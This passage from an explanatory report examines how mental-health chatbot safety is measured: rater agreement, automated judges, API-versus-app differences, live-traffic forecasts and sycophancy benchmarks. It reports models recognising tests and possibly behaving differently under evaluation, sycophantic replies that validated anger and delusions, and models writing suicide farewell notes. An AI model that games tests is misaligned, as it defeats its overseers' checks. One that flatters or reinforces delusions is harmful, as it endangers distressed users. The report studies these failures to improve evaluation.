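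An ICC can be low partly because the replies are all about equally good, which leaves little real difference to detect. That can't explain the ratings for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. Averaging those scores produces a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. DistressBench includes a disclaimer criterion in nearly all its rubrics, so it in effect applies the stricter psychiatrist's standard.

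Bentley and colleagues probably got higher agreement because their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about safety. Their six clinicians also worked for the same company, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialities and outlooks. Specific items are easier to agree on, but they are narrower. Two clinicians can agree that a chatbot asked about suicide and still disagree about whether it asked too early or too coldly.

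Extra practice doesn't necessarily settle such differences. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with adolescents, calibrated their ratings over two rounds and 30 conversations but still found it difficult to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

### Which qualities automated judges rank well

Automated judges are more reliable for some qualities than for others. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025; published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026) introduces two datasets for studying this. MentalBench-100k contains 10,000 messages and replies from counselling sources, some of them reworded by AI, along with nine language-model replies to each message. For MentalAlign-70k, three experts with psychiatric training and four automated judges rated all ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from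 this set on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

The table gives the range across the four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini). Consistency is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that measures how well a judge's scores rise and fall with the experts', ignoring any general leniency. The last column gives this leniency in points on a five-point scale.

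| Quality | Consistency with experts | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

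The judges were reliable on guidance and informativeness. They inflated scores for empathy the most, and their consistency on it is less certain than it looks. Claude's consistency, for example, is estimated at 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Badawi and colleagues consider the judges unreliable on safety and relevance, and recommend human oversight for both.

The poor result for safety resembles the problem with kappa. The experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference for a judge to reproduce. The study therefore doesn't show whether the judges would catch dangerous replies.

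Even the good results apply only to comparisons between models. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 messages before calculating consistency, so a judge could rank the models' guidance correctly and still be wrong about many individual replies. This is enough for choosing between two models, but not for picking out the replies a developer needs to fix.

### Faults that automated judges missed in CounselBench

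In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked at individual faults in answers. They took 100 real questions from a public forum where therapists answer anonymous users, and collected four answers to each: the therapist answer with the most votes and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five mental-health professionals, drawn from a pool of 100, rated each answer. They didn't know that any of the answers came from AI.

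| Source of answers | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Ratings that flagged medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% |

The professionals liked Llama's answers best but flagged them for medical advice twice as often as GPT-4's. They objected to advice that only a licensed professional should give after assessing the person, such as recommending a particular therapy technique. Their most common complaint about the Llama answers they rated poorly was that the model generalised or made assumptions without knowing enough about the person. A fluent, warm answer can easily have this fault, since sounding specific about a stranger often requires guessing. The therapists' answers drew the same complaint, and more flags for medical advice than any model's.

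These professionals agreed well, with alphas between 0.72 and 0.83, even though they used broad scales like those in the psychiatrists' study. The answers may have been easier to tell apart. About a third of GPT-4's answers, for example, were refusals with a referral to a professional.

Nine language models then judged the same answers using the same criteria, and most gave higher scores than the professionals did. For toxicity, which covers harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language, every judge gave minimal scores throughout, even where professionals had found a problem. When asked to copy out problematic sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two professionals had marked.

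Li and colleagues also report that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 overall, while the professionals ranked it below. The professionals' averages differed by only 0.02 points, so this disagreement is much weaker evidence against the judges than the sentences they missed.

In a second test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific faults, such as recommending a medication or sounding judgmental. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each answer had the fault its question was meant to provoke. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its answers to the questions targeting this fault, while the older GPT-4 did so in 20%.

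Automated judges matched the professionals' verdicts in 63% to 74% of cases. But the professionals found the fault in only about 26% of answers, so a judge that never reported it would have agreed with them about 74% of the time, as often as the best automated judge. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most of the faults and raises few false alarms. The highest F1 score was 0.50 out of 1.

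An automated judge may miss some problems because it reads too literally. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compared an automated judge with an expert on 30 replies to adolescents. The two gave identical ratings to 77% of the replies, and most disagreements arose where the expert inferred a meaning that the wording didn't state. For example, someone who says their family would manage fine without them may be hinting at suicide, and a literal judge could miss the harm in a reply that congratulates the family on its independence.

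A majority vote among several models, as in DistressBench, can cancel out errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share, such as the near-universal failure to notice toxic sentences in CounselBench. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that none of three leading models was reliable for grading the safety of mental-health conversations, and argues against simply averaging their scores. It also lists known biases that models may share, including a preference for longer replies.

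### Readers outside the conversation

Several studies have found that ordinary readers rate AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 556 participants, who read descriptions of personal experiences and compared AI and human replies. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. They also did so when they knew who had written each reply.

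This is good evidence that a model can write a compassionate text, but weaker evidence that it can do crisis work, in which a responder listens, asks questions and adjusts to the answers.

Other experiments show that ratings also depend on who people believe wrote the reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one in which every participant received a reply written by AI but randomly labeled as written by a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies labeled as human as more empathetic. They rated these replies lower the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit the text.

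Labelling a reply as AI-written seems to reduce the AI's advantage without always removing it. The professionals in CounselBench rated answers without knowing that AI had written some of them, but someone using ChatGPT knows that no person is writing to them. Blind ratings therefore don't capture how this knowledge can change the way a reply feels. People also react differently to knowing that a reply comes from AI. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another recognised the bot and still felt that it was trying to understand.

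Even a reader who knows the source can't easily judge what a reply did for someone else. Suppose a man writes that his brother has died, and the chatbot answers that grief has no timetable and that he should be gentle with himself. A reader might give this full marks. But the man may have heard the same sentence from six people that day, or he may have wanted help deciding whether to attend the funeral, where he would see the father who used to hit him. The reader doesn't know any of this and won't find out whether he went to the funeral.

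Some studies ask readers to guess whether a reply would help. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teachers, coaches, counsellors and other people experienced in giving advice compared chatbot replies with top-voted Reddit comments on posts about self-discipline. They preferred the chatbot replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit, but the study did not measure whether the original posters benefited. The raters also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-4o was the most common identifiable model in the Stanford-led collection of chat logs involving delusions. Rating single replies about self-discipline could not have shown how the model would behave over weeks with a deluded user.

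The person in the conversation has information that readers of the transcript lack, which is why AttuneBench used participants' own labels. But people can misjudge whether a reply helped them. In the Oxford medical trial, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots, even though they did worse at naming a relevant condition.

### When a judge agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other

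Supporters of automated judges can point to results in which a judge agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with each other. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared a judge with 27 clinicians, who supplied 488 ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour. The judge's ratings correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a similar result for a jury of three models on medical tasks. If clinicians are the best available standard, these results may seem to show that the judge is valid.

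The judge has part of this advantage because it is more consistent than individual clinicians. Suppose each clinician's rating combines a shared standard with some personal inconsistency that is unrelated to other clinicians' inconsistency. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.41, each clinician's ratings correlate with the shared standard at √0.41, or 0.64. A judge that followed the standard perfectly would therefore correlate with each clinician at 0.64. The actual judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation with the standard of 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77, so it still departed noticeably from what the clinicians had in common.

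Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't show that their shared standard is right. For example, clinicians might all believe that a good reply should open with a crisis line number, but many frightened people might take this as a dismissal and close the app. The rubric would reward the number, the judge would apply the rubric correctly, and every measure of agreement would be excellent, even though the highest-rated replies drove people away. The raters couldn't discover the mistake from the transcripts, because a conversation that stops looks much the same whether the person called for help or gave up.

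The VERA-MH rubric draws on research, clinical guidelines and comments from people who have been suicidal, so it is a much better starting point than a casual reader's opinion. But even clinicians have limited knowledge of what will happen to someone. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. Predicting suicide is a different task from recognising a helpful reply, but both depend on an outcome that the clinician can't see at the time.

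Jafari and colleagues also point out that existing guidelines were written for clinicians who care for a patient over time. A clinician who asks about suicide can watch the patient's face, call a colleague and arrange to meet again the next day. A chatbot can ask the same question but can't do any of those things. Whether the question helps as much when a chatbot asks it depends on how people respond, and raters can all agree about a reply without knowing how people would respond to it.

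## The model tested and the product people use

Judges can score only the text an evaluator gives them, which usually comes from a model's API rather than the app that people in distress use.

### What an app adds

Suppose a woman opens a chatbot app at two in the morning and writes that she can't do this any more. Several things affect what she sees next:

1. The app puts a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, ahead of her message. It may also add memories, which are notes from her earlier chats.
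2. A router, which is software that chooses the model, may send her message to a different one, as OpenAI has done with some sensitive ChatGPT conversations.
3. The model writes a reply, and filters may check it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested that family of models, describes filters that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.
4. The app may show a banner with a crisis line, or a reminder to take a break.

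An evaluator who uses the API usually sees only the model's reply, written with the evaluator's system prompt or no system prompt. OpenAI also runs most of its published safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to check that the model behaves well by itself. For some tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

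If the woman speaks instead of typing, she may get a separate voice model with different weaknesses. OpenAI scored its GPT-Live-1 voice model at 0.96 on difficult prompts about self-harm, up from 0.89 for the earlier voice model. The score for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

Companies also update models without changing their names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the original broke OpenAI's rules in 16.1% of its messages, the May version in 14.8% and the June version in 3.3%. A researcher who tested "GPT-5.5 Instant" in April and published in July would have described a model that ChatGPT users no longer had. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to both a new version in ordinary chats and the July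 version in OpenAI's coding and work products.

The tested model and the product can also differ in how much reasoning they do. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in the product, because most people use something close to it. A benchmark run at maximum effort measures a slower and more expensive model than most people use.

### The same conversations on the website and through the API

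*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ChatGPT's website with the API. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, psychosis, mania and home-made scientific theories. Each opening was used in four conversations, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 on both the website and the API, for a total of 56. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

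Two assistants scored each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They also rated how strong each behaviour was, from 1 to 3.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than on the website. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, and the API results exaggerated that improvement.

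The comparison used only one conversation per opening message in each setting, so some of the differences could be chance. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, shows how large chance differences can be. Across five runs of the same scenario, even the steadiest of three models had scores ranging from 2 to 10 out of 10 on a measure of crisis handling. Some of that variation came from the simulated user, which improvised in each run, but Kirgis and colleagues' simulated user improvised too. Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. The study used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations from influencing later ones but left out any effect of memory.

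Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with results another researcher had collected in August from the same endpoint, the address developers use to reach a model. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but clearly more good than bad in October.

An update probably caused the reversal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The August result still described the August model fairly, and repeating the test revealed a real improvement, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such changes make safety benchmarking practically worthless. The reversal does show that scores should be reported with the date of the test. Another possible explanation for gaps between the app and the API is that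 the two may not receive an update on the same day.

### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce's evaluation is much larger, covering 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians understand well how seven of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other seven, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are more exploratory.

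Transluce based its simulated users partly on real use, which few other evaluators have been able to do. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users write more like real people. It has also published MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

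This is a better foundation than clinicians' impressions or actors' messages, but the patterns can include only conversations that the companies' scans picked up. A chatbot is also likely to misread people who hide their distress well enough to escape a scan, so the users whose distress is hardest to recognize may still be missing.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more to connect people with human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

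The rates range from 2% to 36%, so a person with psychosis who picks a recent chatbot at random could get one that almost never supports a delusion or one that does so in more than a third of such conversations. These rates come from difficult simulated cases and don't measure how often chatbots support delusions in ordinary use.

The conversations were also fairly short. Transluce's totals of more than one million messages in more than 50,000 conversations imply an average of about 20, far fewer than in a spiral that continues for weeks.

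### Distress inside an ordinary request

Many of the remaining problems arose when a user asked for help with a practical task. For example, a man might say he has stopped sleeping and that his family will be fine without him, then ask ten minutes later for help wording a goodbye letter to his sister. On its own, the request could be about a move abroad, but after his earlier messages it may be preparation for suicide.

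Recent models sometimes wrote such farewell notes, and most were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the writing was about the user. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that".

Newer models also more often did something good and something bad in the same reply, such as urging the man to seek support and then writing the letter. Older models were more likely to write it without expressing concern, so this is some progress. But such a reply would get full marks on a rubric that covered only empathy and a crisis line. Transluce scored 14 behaviours separately, so it could record both the help and the harm.

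Refusing every such request would turn away people with legitimate reasons for asking. People write novels about suicide, and some cope with their own past attempts by writing about them. A terminally ill woman may want help with letters for her children. A chatbot could ask the man what the letter is for before writing anything. Many models neglect this kind of risk exploration.

### Are apps safer?

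OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce found that, apart from the banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Developers can reasonably object that an API test leaves out the app's safeguards, but they can't assume the app will correct the bad replies the test finds.

Transluce's finding is compatible with the large differences that Kirgis and colleagues found. In their study, the website was better for one model and worse for the other, so it had no general advantage. Transluce's finding also doesn't rule out large differences in particular models or behaviours, and it covers only recent models.

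The exception for banners could matter a lot, because DistressBench takes points off a reply with no suitable resources even though an app might show a crisis line directly above it. But a banner doesn't replace other parts of a good response, such as asking a question or declining to write a goodbye letter.

Other companies build their own products on the same models, with their own prompts and rules, so a test of ChatGPT is weak evidence of how those products behave. Chacón Sartori designed EMPATH so that it can test such a finished chatbot, but the published results cover only three models, tested outside any product. Their overall scores were within 0.74 points of each other on a ten-point scale, but their scores on individual measures differed by up to six points.

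### Hard cases and live traffic

Unlike outsiders, developers can examine their products' replies to real users. OpenAI therefore measures the same conduct in two ways. Its offline evaluations test a model on a fixed set of hard cases before release. Its online measurements estimate how often bad replies occur in live traffic, either after release or in a trial with some ChatGPT users.

The October 2025 update shows how much the results can differ. The table compares the new default model with the August version, except in the last column, where clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The third column can be calculated from the second. For instance, failures on the psychosis and mania test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

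| Area | Passed the hard automated test | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All the measures show an improvement, but its size varies widely between them. The automated test gives the largest figure for psychosis and for emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked on these areas before the update, and a developer's own test tends to give higher scores for changes the developer has been working on. The clinicians' figures are lower, but they have a different baseline, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

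OpenAI picks hard test cases on which its existing models did badly. According to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these cases are also typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. In live traffic, most conversations are easier, the app's safeguards are on, and users respond to what the new model says.

The following example uses invented failure rates to show how these differences affect the numbers. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 5,000 in every ten million. Suppose 200 of those 5,000 are as hard as the test cases.

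| | Messages | Failures before an update | Failures after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the test | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Other messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | 4,800 | 48 (1%) | 72 (1.5%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 68 | 82 |

Before the update, the developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 10% on hard cases, 1.4% on messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, or 0.0007% on all messages. After the update, the failure rate on hard cases has halved, but the number of bad replies to real people has risen by a fifth.

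### When the two measurements disagree

Test results and measurements from live use sometimes disagree. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the hard test of emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812), but it did better in early live measurements, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous model in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, where 9.9% of its messages broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during its online trial and wrote that it would investigate the difference.

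The live result may be wrong, because bad replies are so rare that a trial can easily miss an increase. OpenAI describes the error bars on such early measurements as wide. The hard test can detect a weakness that affects very few people, who may be the ones in the most danger. A developer that relied only on live figures to decide whether to release a model could make things worse for these people without seeing it in the data.

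### Forecasting live behaviour

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried a method that combines the two. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Like DelusionEval, this is a replay evaluation, but it uses ordinary conversations in their natural proportions. An automated judge then counted the bad replies, and after the release the team compared this forecast with live traffic.

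The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's hard test cases did so in seven of 13, about as often as a coin toss. This seriously weakens the case for treating a better score on hard cases as evidence that real users will get fewer bad replies. But 13 cases is a small sample, and it spans several kinds of content, with conversations about distress making up at most part of it.

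Replay also has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast, for an unrelated kind of misbehaviour, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers also left out temporary chats and chats from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People writing about suicide may be especially likely to choose one of those options, in which case the forecast would miss some of the most important conversations.

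OpenAI now publishes such forecasts. It predicted that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% of all replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the hard simulated conversations about mental health, the failure rate fell from 18.0% to 0.9%. A reader who saw only the simulated results would expect a much larger change in ordinary use than OpenAI predicted.

### Small failure rates and a billion users

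A failure rate that looks negligible can still affect many people. At a billion weekly users, OpenAI's 2025 estimate for suicidal planning or intent amounts to 1.5 million people a week. The share of them who get a seriously bad reply is invented here:

| Share who get a seriously bad reply | People per week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75,000 |
| 1% | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 150 |

A developer could accurately describe the second row as 99% safe. The rate also has to refer to people, while many tests count replies. If each reply has an independent chance f of being seriously bad, a person who receives n replies has this chance of getting at least one:

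P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of replies are bad and each person gets ten replies, 9.6% of people, or about 143,000 a week, would get at least one bad reply. Failures cluster in certain conversations, so the true number would be lower, but some of those people would get several bad replies.

Failure rates this small are also hard to measure. If a test finds no failures in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Transluce's totals average roughly 650 conversations per model variant. A variant with no failures in 650 conversations could still fail in up to 0.46% of similar ones. For 1.5 million people, that would be nearly 7,000 failures a week. Real users' conversations are probably easier on average than Transluce's, so the real number is probably smaller. Still, finding "almost no instances" in a test of this size doesn't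 rule out thousands of cases in a product used by a billion people.

Multiplying a published rate by total usage can also give an implausible total. If OpenAI's forecast of 0.02% applied to all of the 2.5 billion messages sent to ChatGPT each day in 2025, it would mean 500,000 disallowed mental-health replies a day. But OpenAI has also estimated that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 250,000 a day, half the number of disallowed replies. The disallowed category is broader, since it includes isolated delusions, but OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so false alarms could make up much of the total. The forecast is more useful for comparing two models, because similar labelling errors should affect both.

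### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and researchers can search that reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. When a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show, OpenAI calls this "oversight gaming".

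Williams and colleagues found that models recognised traditional evaluations as tests far more often than they suspected a test in real traffic. When the evaluations replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real traffic. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of the alignment results in its GPT-6 Astra system card. Those results cover matters such as whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its assigned task.

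Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of being tested probably misses some cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so a low count of mentions is weaker evidence that a newer model didn't recognise the test.

None of this shows that a model treats a distressed person differently when it identifies the conversation as a likely test, and direct evidence seems to be lacking. In a suspected safety test, a model might offer a crisis line it would otherwise have left out, which would make the score too high. Or it might play along as if nobody were in danger, as the Qwen model in DelusionEval often did when it treated a conversation as fiction. In the August 2026 results on self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the test but no worse with real users, which doesn't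 fit the idea that models simply behave better in tests. The test cases were much harder, though, which could hide a modest effect.

Simulated users may give a model many clues that they aren't real. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, and kept chatting throughout. GPT-5 responded positively and continued the conversation.

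Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model two versions of the same distressed conversation, one with the clumsy signs of a simulation and one edited to read like a real chat, and comparing the replies. They would need many pairs and repeated runs, because a model's replies to the same messages vary. They would also have to keep the danger equally clear in both versions, or they might attribute a difference in replies to the model's awareness of being tested when the danger was just harder to recognize in one version.

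## Replies that please and replies that help

Even when a test uses the right product and the model behaves as it does in ordinary use, the test scores only the chatbot's replies. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister over money she owes him. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense and that she should be the one to call. He gives the reply a thumbs-up and waits for her to call. Three months later they still aren't speaking, and he may be worse off because he followed the advice.

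Ratings collected straight after a conversation show whether people liked it. Researchers can use a follow-up survey to ask whether people acted on it, though some will misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. To find out whether people are better off, researchers need to measure their mood, symptoms or relationships some weeks later and compare the results with those of similar people who used a different chatbot or none. Ratings cost far less to collect, so researchers may be tempted to use them in place of the other measures.

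### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it had to withdraw within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used the product.

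The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the unease of a few testers and released the model.

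The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the updated model, which flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

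The A/B test probably measured users' approval correctly, but OpenAI mistakenly treated that approval as evidence that the model was good for them. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to hold back a model over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It gave no figures for any of the original tests, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

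### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's account also describes how this kind of training works:

1. The model receives a message and writes several replies.
2. Reward signals score each reply. They may cover whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like such replies.
3. The training software combines these signals, giving some more weight than others.
4. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

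The result depends heavily on the weights. In a simplified version with only two signals, the reward for a reply is:

R = (1 − w)q + wa

Here q is the reply's quality, a is how much users approve of it, and w is the weight given to approval. The following scores are invented. The frank reply tells the man that shouting was a mistake, and the flattering one tells him he was right.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward when w = 0.2 | Reward when w = 0.5 |
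|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank reply until the weight on approval passes about 0.43, then favours the flattering one. Near that point, a small change in the weighting can reverse which reply the model learns to give.

This resembles OpenAI's early explanation. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

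This could happen without anyone at the company wanting a flattering model. Ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But if people are a little more likely to approve of replies that take their side, training on millions of ratings will also make the model more likely to side with users. An A/B test that relies on the same ratings is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it favors the same replies.

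Sycophancy can come from preference datasets as well as thumbs ratings. Developers use these datasets to train models towards the replies people favour, and Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that they reward sycophantic behaviour. Developers may also get little credit for removing flattery. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise advice with guidance from experts, the advice became less sycophantic, but raters didn't consistently prefer it.

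### A measure of social sycophancy

Older tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Advice about a quarrel usually has no single correct answer to check against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues therefore defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image someone wants to maintain in front of others. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures five behaviours in replies to requests for personal advice. The table compares the average for eight older models with answers written by people, on about 3,000 open-ended questions.

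| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of giving direct advice | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking, with no practical change | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

The fifth behaviour is telling users they did nothing wrong when they were at fault. To measure it, the researchers used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were at fault. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. Reddit users judged that they should have taken the rubbish home, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared 42% of the people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

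The table alone doesn't prove that the models did anything bad. Distressed people often need emotional reassurance, and a rubric for crisis support would reward it. The human-written comparison answers may also have been too blunt. The behaviour measured with the Reddit posts is the clearest warning sign, although the forum's users aren't a moral authority either.

A newer version of the test reduces this problem by describing each conflict twice, once from each person's side. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both people that they aren't at fault. The researchers don't have to decide who was right, because the model has contradicted itself. A model that answered at random would clear both people in 25% of pairs.

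In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) applied this version to four newer models, both in the consumer apps and through the API. They used 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. The percentages below combine moral sycophancy with emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

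| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, so an API test would have understated the sycophancy the public encounters. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app because its moral sycophancy was 43.0% there, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese social norms may partly explain this difference, but that seems doubtful because the same Chinese company provides both the app and the API. The app may instead have different instructions, which outsiders can't see.

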